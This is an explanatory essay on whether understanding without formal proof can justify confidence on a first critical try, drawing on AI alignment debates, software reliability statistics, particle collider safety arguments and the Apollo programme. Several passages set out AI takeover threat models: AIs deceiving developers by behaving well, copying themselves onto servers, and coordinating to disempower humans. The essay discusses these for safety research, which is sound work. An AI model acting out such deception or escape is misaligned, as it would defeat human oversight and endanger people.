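# Can understanding without formal proof justify confidence on a first critical try?

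## What is a first critical try, and what could justify confidence in one?

A first critical try is the first attempt at something where failure would prevent any further attempt. In most engineering, people can try again after a failure. A firm can redesign its first kettle if it leaks, and a programmer can fix code that crashes and rerun it. But a country that loses a war for its survival cannot rebuild its defences and fight the war again.

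The phrase "first critical try" comes from the debate about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Some researchers expect AI systems to become able to take control of the world from people. If the first such system were misaligned, there might be nobody able to fix it and try again, so developers would need good grounds for confidence beforehand. A mathematical proof of safety would be one such ground, but the engineers who put people on the Moon or started the first nuclear reactor had no such proof. They had a good understanding of their machines and some margin for error. Researchers disagree about whether that could ever be enough for AI.

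### Yudkowsky's claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularized the phrase "first critical try" in June 2022, in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Item 3 concerns the first time anyone runs a system at what he called a dangerous level of intelligence. A system would qualify if it could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or if it could get onto the internet without permission and pay a stranger to assemble dangerous nanotechnology.

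He wrote that developers can first gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, because mistakes with those are survivable, but that once a dangerous system is running, a bad enough mistake leaves nobody to learn from it. He thought humanity would find out within a hundred years which alignment ideas work if it had unlimited retries, so he was not calling alignment impossible. He was also not asking for proof, and wrote that he would settle for an AI that did some very large and useful job with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

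Yudkowsky restated the argument in 2026 and proposed calling the problem "irretrievability" because "one shot" had been misread too often. (In machine learning, "one shot" also describes a model learning a task from a single example.) He applies the new term to a whole project, not to each step in it. Someone starting a shoe company can throw away a dozen bad shoes, but can't keep the company going once the money runs out. A project can be irretrievable even when it has a means of repair. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, but in 1982 an update intended for the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update.

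He again grants that earlier experiments teach people something, but says they don't teach enough. Every experiment that people can be sure to survive uses an AI too weak to take over, and a capable AI may be aware of that. He compares it to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. He adds that the step from a safe laboratory system to one that could kill everyone changes far more than the step from a NASA test chamber to space, and that AI researchers understand their machines far less well than space engineers understand theirs. That is plausible, but the size of the step doesn't by itself show how much of the earlier knowledge will still apply, and neither do comparisons with space probes and wars.

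### "Nothing" or "not enough"

Yudkowsky thinks his critics have been answering a claim he never made. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) accused him of conflating the claim that alignment must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments before that try. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, he wrote, along with theoretical questions they could not answer and standards for interpreting an AI's inner workings that they could not meet, so they had plenty of ordinary research to do. He thought the larger problem was institutional, because companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late.

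Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he always meant "not enough". Item 3 supports them, since he explicitly grants there that weaker systems yield information. But the charge has some basis, because elsewhere in the list he suggests that this information is limited. In item 13 he argues that many problems will not appear in systems weak enough to be safe. One such problem is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem appears neither unusually early nor unusually late, about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would first appear only after AIs had begun to deceive. Christiano answered that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the other problems hardly matter, and if they succeed, they can study the rest.

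The remaining disagreement is over how much of what people learn from weaker systems still holds for a system that could take over. Yudkowsky expects a drastic change between the two. Christiano expects developers to keep training AI as its intelligence gradually increases, without having to survive a single leap. Neither gave a number, and Christiano noted that he was stating his disagreements mostly without argument.

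### When such a try would occur

In 2024, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, defined the first critical try more precisely as the first time any AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it would succeed in killing or disempowering all humans if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what AI chooses to do rather than on its inability to kill or disempower them.

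A first critical try may happen without anyone noticing, and more such tries may follow as developers build stronger systems. Suppose the first such system has probability p₁ of bringing disaster, the second has probability p₂, and so on, and that these chances are independent. The probability that disaster never comes is then the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… With a constant risk of 1% per system, the probability of avoiding disaster is about 37% after a hundred systems and keeps falling towards zero. It stays above zero in the long run only if the risks add up to a finite total. Risks that shrink in proportion to 1/n do not, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Independence is the weak assumption, since a first system that turned out well might help to make its successors safe.

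Carlsmith also considers groups of AIs that could take over if they coordinated, though none could alone. This case is hard to rule out because the best defence against one powerful AI may be other powerful AIs that guard computer networks or watch for misbehaviour, and those AIs might join the takeover. People could even lose control without the AIs coordinating. One AI might copy itself onto servers in one country, and an unconnected one might do the same elsewhere a few days later, until there were too many escapes to contain. If the two escapes were six months apart, people would have a better chance of dealing with the first before the second began.

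### Grounds for confidence

Some critical tries are no cause for worry. Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. Anyone who takes a sip makes a critical try with respect to the assumption that the water contains no deadly poison, and would learn nothing useful from being wrong. People reasonably drink anyway because the assumption is almost certainly true. An error is more serious when it can't be undone, but that doesn't determine how likely it is.

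Confidence in the bottled water rests mainly on the many similar bottles people have already drunk safely. Such a record supports confidence only as far as the new case resembles the old ones. Years of good behaviour by AI systems that were unable to take over are therefore not a record of how systems behave when they can.

Conceptual understanding is a model of how something works that is good enough to predict its behaviour in conditions not yet tested. Carlsmith imagines a new, small-scale experiment near a supervolcano. Nobody has tried that exact experiment, but a geologist can conclude that it is safe by comparing the energy it releases with the energy involved in an eruption. Engineers usually add a margin, the distance between what they expect a system to face and what it can withstand, in case the model is somewhat wrong. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, an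 optimistic forum post, applies this idea to alignment by comparing it to a bridge, arguing that engineers do not have to build the same bridge a hundred times if the blueprints are good enough. That is true of bridges, but engineers have usually built many similar ones, and the blueprints for alignment are themselves in dispute.

A formal proof shows, through steps that can each be checked, that a mathematical model of a system has a precisely stated property, which engineers call its specification. A proof can cover infinitely many cases, while testing covers a few. But the proof is about the model, and someone still has to establish that the real system matches the model and that the specification captures what people care about.

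Real projects combine these grounds for confidence. Carlsmith remarks that people sometimes get complicated technical things right the first time, and mentions the Moon landing. They generally do it by working in lower-stakes settings that resemble the dangerous one until they have learned enough to be confident. He thinks the real worry about AI is that no safe setting resembles the dangerous one closely enough. That claim needs its own argument, separate from the argument that a first critical try is coming.

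### Deconfusion

Sometimes people lack both data and the concepts they need to ask a sensible question. In 2018, Nate Soares, writing for Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, called the remedy "deconfusion", meaning research that lets people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

His example is infinity. At ten years old he could only puzzle over how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and why subtracting infinity from both sides seems to make eight equal zero. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty he no longer was, although he was no better a mathematician than they were, because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out in between. In Cantor's sense, two collections have the same size if their members pair off one to one. Adding eight new items to the front of the list 1, 2, 3, … doesn't change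 its size, because the new list still pairs off with the old one by a shift of eight places. Subtraction, unlike addition, has no consistent meaning for infinite sizes, so the step that made eight equal zero is not available.

People can also pass clear concepts on to others. Soares gives the example of Michael Faraday, who could convey his intuitions about electromagnetism only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and put it into a few equations that others could learn and build on.

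This aim differs from proof and comes before it. A proof needs a specification, and nobody can specify a property they cannot yet describe coherently. Soares thought alignment was still at that stage. For instance, some dangers seem to begin only when an AI reasons about the real world, as a hunter-gatherer does and a chess program does not, but he could not say exactly what the difference is. MIRI wanted the people who would one day build a safe AI to see the problem clearly. It did not expect its results to tell them directly how to build one. Such work could succeed completely without producing any theorem about the safety of an actual system.

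Outsiders have trouble judging whether it has succeeded, though. Soares conceded that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with weak support from practical demonstrations. Someone can feel less confused and still be wrong, so the usual check is whether the new concepts yield predictions that come true.

### Positions on what would be enough

Researchers who accept that AI may involve a first critical try hold roughly four positions on it.

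- Some want a formal proof. Tests cover only some of the cases, they reason, and where one failure is final, developers need a guarantee that covers them all.
- Yudkowsky and his colleagues think that understanding would do, but that nobody has it. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods.
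- Christiano and Carlsmith think that understanding, combined with experiments on weaker systems, may do. They expect at least some of what people learn where mistakes are survivable to hold where mistakes are not.
- Others hope to avoid a single critical try altogether. If the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to every AI system, no one system's failure has to be final.

People often mistake the second position for the first, partly because MIRI published so much mathematics. Yudkowsky rejected this reading in 2026, writing that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle and that MIRI knew this from the start.

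Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, gives the fullest outline of an experimental approach. He calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". First, developers would make sure that the AI follows instructions on what he calls safe inputs, situations where it has no real chance of getting away with rogue behaviour. Second, they would make sure that it is not behaving well there in order to mislead them about what it would do elsewhere. Third, they would study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another, until they could justifiably expect it to follow instructions on dangerous inputs too. Fourth, they would give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour on those dangerous inputs. Carlsmith considers the first three steps deep challenges, and he is not sure that the outline counts as a plan.

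Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, makes a related proposal in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He expects models to become too sophisticated for people to check whether training has worked. Developers would then have to "one-shot" alignment, using a training method they trust in advance. He suspects that the strongest evidence for such a method will come from trying it on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately misalign in ways they know how to detect. The strength of this evidence would depend on how closely the deliberate misalignment resembles misalignment that arises naturally.

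Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, sees a meaningful risk that people will irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. In November he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk of a takeover within a year looked more like 10% than 1%. According to Patel's summary, he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to find the solution during the rapid advance itself.

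One way to avoid a single critical try is to ensure that no AI can ever take over alone. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible and worth working for, but he is much less hopeful about preventing groups of superhuman AIs from holding such power collectively. A reader commenting on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* suggests that it may turn out to be fairly easy to make a superintelligence that accepts correction, in which case the whole framework would not really apply. Developers could repair their other mistakes as they found them. As with Viking's antenna, though, they would still have to get the acceptance of correction right before they relied on it.

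### Olah's scale

The amount of understanding needed depends on how hard alignment is. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of possible difficulties with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* divides this scale into finer steps.

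Hubinger wrote in late 2025 that alignment could still very possibly be as hard as "Apollo". He thought developers had so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems, because people could still read what a model had done and see whether it was misaligned. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) places the difficulty between the steam engine and Apollo, but still expresses doubt that researchers will finish in time. This placement relies on chatbots' rough estimates of the effort each feat took, so it deserves little weight.

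Some readers take the scale to measure total effort, which leaves out how many attempts people get. Engineers had useful steam engines for a long time while boilers kept exploding, and they learned from the explosions. Alignment could take no more work than the steam engine and still go fatally wrong if the first failure left nobody to carry on. The far end of the scale also seems to measure a different kind of difficulty. A government can pursue an Apollo programme by adding money and people, whereas P versus NP probably needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

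## How sure can an argument make us about something never tried?

Nobody has a record of something never tried, so confidence in a first critical try has to come from an argument that connects it to things people have already observed. Physicists have used such arguments to put the chance of a particle accelerator destroying the Earth below one in a trillion per year. But people make mistakes in their arguments far more often than once in a trillion.

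### What testing can show

Suppose a device has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a result with a chance of 5% or less counts as surprising, n straight successes become surprising once p reaches the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit on p is about 3/n.

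Under the statistical rule of three, n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Three hundred trials without a failure support a limit of about 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one in twenty such test programmes would end without a failure. The approximation is inaccurate when n is very small. A single success rules out only failure rates above 95%, and before the first trial there are no results to rule out any rate.

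Engineers often quote a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one test system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar answer by modelling an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the program a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without one. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. The observer would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting another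 billion.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to see a failure in flight software that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program fails about once in ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average. Running ten copies at once would cut the wait to about 114,000 years, and running ten thousand would cut it to 114 years.

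Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap, because the most frequent faults get fixed first and the rarer ones take longer to appear. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after one repair to less than 0.1% after six. If the trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 repairs to reach the aviation standard, and the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

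Faster testing can help. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computers had made it feasible to simulate far more hours of operation. They thought other doubts then became more important, such as whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers were correct. AI developers can similarly run millions of tests in a day, but the rule of three covers only situations like those in the tests, and the tests can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over.

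### Beliefs held before the test

Some complex products are extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew this from years of using many copies. Anyone who wants the same confidence before a product is used must already have most of it before testing. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a tester who wants to conclude that a product has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The tester must more or less believe that conclusion before the test begins.

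In older kinds of engineering, beliefs about an untried design can have good support. Engineers use design methods based on well-understood theory, change trusted designs only a little at a time, build prototypes to find flaws, and add safety margins. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a margin requires that someone can identify the stress and that the system responds to it smoothly, so that surviving a heavy load is evidence about lighter ones. Software usually meets neither condition, since it tends to fail because of an odd combination of events rather than too great a load.

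A method's track record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a way of building software has succeeded all n times it was tried, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, that is 90%. This figure holds only if the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

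In 2011 the two authors rejected a common reading of their work, shared by critics and supporters, that there is a fixed limit on what anyone can show about software, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on what people already know about systems of its kind, and it changes as they learn more. So the tests of 1993 don't rule out high confidence before a first use, but they do mean that nearly all of it has to come from reasoning.

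### When the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what follows from the fact that such reasoning may contain a mistake. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. An expert who calculates odds of one in a billion has found P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. Everyone else needs to know P(X), which includes the chance that the expert is wrong:

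P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The table works this out for several sets of illustrative figures.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
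| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 17 |

In the top row, the case where the argument is sound contributes a risk of one in a billion, and the case where it is wrong contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. Nearly all the risk comes from argument failure, where the reasoning behind a safety claim is wrong. Making the expert's figure smaller barely lowers the total, as the second row shows. Only a more reliable argument, or some reason to expect safety even if the argument fails, would lower it substantially.

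The third row is Ord and colleagues' example. They took the 1 in 1,000 from research on how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is a rough guide at best, because physics may well be more careful than medicine, some retractions are for misconduct, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

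The risk if the argument is wrong is even harder to estimate, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects enough faulty proofs of true theorems to suggest that most faulty proofs in mathematics have true conclusions.

Ord and colleagues split the chance of a mistake into three parts to make it easier to judge. The theory may be inadequate, the model that applies the theory to the case may leave something out, or someone may get the calculation wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which it loses heat, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating the rocks. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the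 predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Doubt about an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion pushes the estimate upwards, because the true risk can be only slightly lower than that but could be far higher. With a middling estimate, doubt could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. The authors also apply the formula to their own method. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the method is mistaken and that one in a billion was right. The remaining 10% chance that the answer is one in a million still raises the overall risk to about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

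The formula changes tiny probabilities the most, but nobody claims that the risk from advanced AI is as low as one in a billion. The bottom row of the table, whose figures are invented, is closer to the case of advanced AI. A claimed risk of 1% rises to nearly 6% if the argument for it has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong and a wrong argument means a 50% chance of disaster. A young field has little history from which to judge how often its arguments fail. This is a problem for any AI safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

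### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tried their method on the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN built to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that it might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried that it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, or tip empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light. If any of these had happened, there would have been no second attempt.

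The main reply treats natural collisions as the record of trials. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many of them with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon and the stars are still there. By the rule of three, such an enormous number of collisions without a failure means the failure rate must be tiny. The engineers could use this argument without a complete theory of strange matter, as long as they showed that the natural collisions resembled theirs in the ways relevant to the risk.

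A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so whatever the collision makes flies onwards at great speed. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products may be slow enough to stay and do harm. A 1999 analysis for an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, therefore used cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any dangerous lumps of strange matter, stars that were forming would absorb them, and those stars would then explode. The analysts used astronomers' counts of exploding stars to derive a risk below two in a billion per year of operation. But the argument has about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step adds up to 0.3%, more than a million times the risk it was meant to establish.

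In 2005, when the American machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a subtler flaw. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because anyone who looks for evidence must be living on a planet that survived. Even if such disasters were common, the few remaining observers would see the same unbroken record. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with a model of when planets form. If disasters were frequent, most observers would find themselves on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. The repaired argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the official conclusion held even though the original argument for it had contained a real mistake.

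In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a layered argument about black holes. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge. The Earth would then stop the ones that cosmic rays make, and its survival would again count as evidence. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, they could pass through the Earth but would get stuck in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. They would then have destroyed such stars long ago, but astronomers still see old ones.

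Layers help because each one matters only if the previous one fails. If three arguments each had a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and the mistakes were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. But we can't expect independence when the same physicists rely on the same background theories. In software, separate teams have written versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Experiments found that the versions failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

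Physicists had published no odds for a black-hole disaster, though *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Ord and colleagues thought such a figure could not settle the matter, because the argument behind it might be wrong. They wrote that if society would accept a thousand expected deaths from the collider, then with 6.5 billion lives at stake, the risk of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued that it was. They concluded that the latest safety report should not be the final word.

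According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Mangano objected, "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord replied that the analysis was for experiments that could end humanity, since people can correct other mistakes afterwards. In the paper, he and his co-authors add that dropping a pencil raises no such worry, because nobody knows of a way it could destroy the world and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

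Mangano's complaint is partly justified, because a general error rate is weak evidence about any one experiment. The important number is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, and it looks much lower for the collider than the 1 in 100 in the worked example. Black holes would have to form, and the physics would have to be wrong in several particular ways at once. But this reasoning is itself an argument that someone has to make. The collider has since run for years without harm, but that tells us almost nothing about who was right, because it would most likely have done so even if the risk had been one in a million.

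### Probability of perfection

So far we have tried to show that failures are rare, but we can also try to show that the fault that would cause them is absent. Butler and Finelli observe that software doesn't wear out as hardware does. A program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification from the day it goes into service, and its failures look random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably. It therefore makes sense to ask for the probability that a program has no faults, which Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby called its probability of perfection.

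This kind of confidence behaves differently over time. If a program fails at a rate f per hour, the chance that it gets through n hours is (1 − f)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero however small f is. Now suppose instead that there is a probability q that the program contains a fault, and that a faulty program fails at the rate f. The chance of getting through n hours is

(1 − q) + q(1 − f)ⁿ

Only the second part shrinks with use, so the total never falls below 1 − q. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a thousand aircraft flying for 30 years have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a system that meets the one-in-a-billion standard. If we were 95% sure that the system had no fault, the chance of a failure would be lower, at most 5%, even after a thousand years.

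Running a program without failure can even increase confidence that it has no faults. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the program has a fault that would cause one failure per million hours on average. A faulty program has about a 37% chance of surviving its first million hours, whereas a perfect one is certain to, so after a million hours without failure the chance that the program is faulty drops from 5% to about 2%. This doesn't work for very rare faults, because a million hours would hardly ever reveal them.

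The same distinction affects the earlier calculation about a series of AI systems, in which an independent 1% risk per system left about a 37% chance of avoiding disaster after a hundred systems. If the 1% were instead the chance of a single flaw in a method that all hundred shared, the chance of avoiding disaster would stay at 99% or above. This holds only if each new system shares whatever made the first one safe. Developers often retrain and replace AI systems, and a change can introduce a new fault.

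In their 2012 paper, Littlewood and Rushby used the idea to combine two safeguards. A nuclear plant, for example, might have two shutdown systems. System A is complex and fails on one demand in 10,000, a rate that testing could establish. System B is so simple that engineers are 99% sure it has no fault. A disaster requires both to fail, and B can fail only if it has a fault, so the chance of disaster on any given demand is at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. Multiplying is valid here because whether B has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. It would be wrong for two ordinary failure rates, because a demand that defeats A may well be hard for B too. The engineers may still be wrong about both numbers at once, for example because both estimates rest on the same misunderstanding of the plant.

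It is hard to justify the 99%. Careful design, inspection and proof are evidence that a system has no faults, and Littlewood and Strigini think they make more sense as evidence of perfection than as evidence for a particular failure rate. But to turn that evidence into a number, we need to know how often these methods have missed faults in the past. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting those figures, even for properties that engineers had supposedly proved.

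### Does extrapolation need theorems?

The cosmic-ray argument and a claim of perfection both rely on extrapolating from cases people have examined to cases they haven't. Two alignment researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah, disagreed about what makes that possible. Kosoy believed that experiments on AI were important but insufficient, because people need a mathematical theory to know what they can safely infer from them. When Shah asked what would not need such a theory, Kosoy gave the example of making a sandwich that morning without one. Shah replied that the ingredients must have been in a slightly new arrangement, yet Kosoy had coped. This raises the question of why we should trust that kind of extrapolation but not the informal kind people use about AI.

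In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, Kosoy replies that human intuition suits making a sandwich because the task resembles ones people have always done. The task also depends on human tastes, which people know from the inside, and anyone who gets it wrong can make another. AI risk differs in all three ways. Kosoy argues that mathematics helps in such unfamiliar territory because it exposes every step to criticism, from others and from the reasoner, and because it lets people reach a sound conclusion from less data. The second advantage matters most when trials are dangerous. Kosoy accepts that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, got far with little theory, and attributes this to a great deal of easy trial and error.

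Shah's main objection concerned assumptions. He imagined a bridge designer who assumes that the force on a bridge will never exceed some limit and proves that the bridge will stand. The bridge then falls because of resonance, in which small, well-timed pushes build up into a large swing. Kosoy answered that resonance follows from the ordinary equations of motion, so a designer who had really proved the bridge stable would have covered resonance even without thinking of it.

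The physics supports Kosoy on this point. In the simplest model, a weight on a spring without friction, a rhythmic push moves the weight 1/|1 − r²| times as far as a steady push of the same strength, where r is the frequency of the push divided by the natural frequency of the spring. At r = 0.95 the factor is about ten, so a rhythmic push at a tenth of the permitted force does as much damage as a steady push at the full permitted force. The equations predict this, but only if the designer lets the loads vary instead of treating them all as steady. In Ord and colleagues' terms, Shah's designer had an adequate theory but an inadequate model.

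Yet this supports part of Shah's worry, since the designer could not have learned from the steady-load proof that the model was too simple. Shah was not against theory, and he agreed that people need some basis for extrapolating, but he doubted that it had to be theorems. He expected that in a complicated environment people would either prove nothing or prove something from assumptions that don't hold. He wrote programs without proving them correct, and his expectations about new ones were usually right. Kosoy replied that a good programmer's informal reasoning is the kind one could turn into a proof on request.

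A mathematician who commented on the essay thought it made mathematics sound too tidy. The commenter wrote that research in pure mathematics is often fuzzy and intuitive, and that mathematicians misunderstand one another's definitions. Kosoy, also a mathematician, acknowledged that intuition plays a role but said people can agree far more easily on whether a proof is valid than on whether an informal argument is.

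Understanding of old cases extends to a new one when the same few mechanisms operate in both. Every pendulum and planet that moves as Newton's laws predict therefore indirectly tests a bridge that nobody has built yet, just as every cosmic ray indirectly tests the collider. A theorem makes the step from mechanism to prediction more reliable, but it can't show that the list of mechanisms is complete. Evidence for that has to come from observation, and in AI it would have to include evidence that no new mechanism appears once a system is able to take over.

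Kosoy later remarked that none of the main participants in the wider debate about theory seemed to have changed their views much. Shah did say that a mathematical definition of safety would change his mind if he believed it captured what people mean by the word.

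## What made the first Moon landing work?

When Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin became the first people to land on the Moon, on 20 July 1969, NASA had no proof that the landing would work. But the agency had flown or rehearsed nearly every part of the mission. Only the stretch from the start of the final descent to the return to lunar orbit was untried.

### The flights before the landing

Most of the mission was still untried in early 1967, according to George Low's opening chapter in *What Made Apollo a Success?* (NASA, 1971). NASA had tested the launch escape system and the capsule's heat protection, the latter at speeds halfway between those of a return from Earth orbit and a return from the Moon. The Saturn V rocket had not flown, and neither had the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon. No astronaut had been to space in an Apollo spacecraft.

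Rocket engineers had usually flown a new first stage with dead weight on top, and added a working second stage only once the first had been proven. In October 1963 George Mueller, in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, told NASA's centres to stop doing this and instead fly all the stages of the Saturn V together with the spacecraft, two or three times without a crew. According to a first-hand account from the centre that developed the rocket, in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, this "all-up" testing sounded unrealistic to older engineers, who had learned not to make more than one major change between flights.

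The new method saved at least several months. But a failure early in a flight would leave the later stages untested, and with everything new at once, the cause might be hard to trace. Apollo Explorer's history *Moonport* calls the all-up decision a calculated risk. Engineers could partly make up for having few flights by measuring more on each one. For Apollo 4, the first flight of the Saturn V, they planned 4,098 in-flight measurements, according to *Moonport*.

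The missions went step by step. The last column of the table gives Low's count of spacecraft anomalies on each crewed flight. The command and service module was the main spacecraft, which carried the crew to lunar orbit and home.

| Flight | What NASA tried for the first time | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 4, November 1967 | The Saturn V, and the heat shield in conditions like those of a return from the Moon | no crew |
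| Apollo 5, January 1968 | The lunar module in space | no crew |
| Apollo 6, April 1968 | Little that was new: a second flight of the Saturn V | no crew |
| Apollo 7, October 1968 | A crew in the command and service module, for 11 days in Earth orbit | 22 |
| Apollo 8, December 1968 | A crew on the Saturn V and in orbit around the Moon, without a lunar module | 8 |
| Apollo 9, March 1969 | A crew in the lunar module, and both craft working together in Earth orbit | 26 |
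| Apollo 10, May 1969 | Both craft working together around the Moon | 38 |
| Apollo 11, July 1969 | Final descent, landing, work on the surface and lift-off from the Moon | 22 |

Apollo 4 went almost perfectly, but NASA still repeated the test with Apollo 6, and the same type of rocket had serious trouble. It shook violently from pogo, in which the engines' thrust and the flow of fuel to them disturb each other until the whole rocket bounces lengthwise. Pogo is related to the resonance that brought down Shah's imaginary bridge, and it had affected earlier rockets too. Two engines on the second stage shut down early, and the third-stage engine would not restart. Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket's design, thought a crew would probably have survived, but NASA quotes him as saying, "With three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon."

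One cause of the engine trouble was a thin fuel line that broke under vibration. It had survived ground tests because the cold line froze the air around it, and the frost damped the shaking. In space there was no air to freeze, so no frost formed. The engineers understood metal, vibration and frost, but they had not thought of this combination.

The next Saturn V carried the three men of Apollo 8 to the Moon, although NASA had checked its fix for pogo only on the ground. NASA chose a lunar orbit for the mission partly because the lunar module was late and partly because robotic Lunar Orbiter probes had shown that navigating around the Moon would be harder to compute than expected. The decision relied heavily on analysis and went against the step-by-step principle more than anything else in the programme.

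After Apollo 9, managers considered landing on the next flight but decided that too much was still unknown. Nobody had operated the lunar module in deep space, communicated with it over lunar distances or brought two spacecraft together in lunar orbit. Apollo 10 did all three and flew the module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface, so the Apollo 11 crew could concentrate on what only a landing could test.

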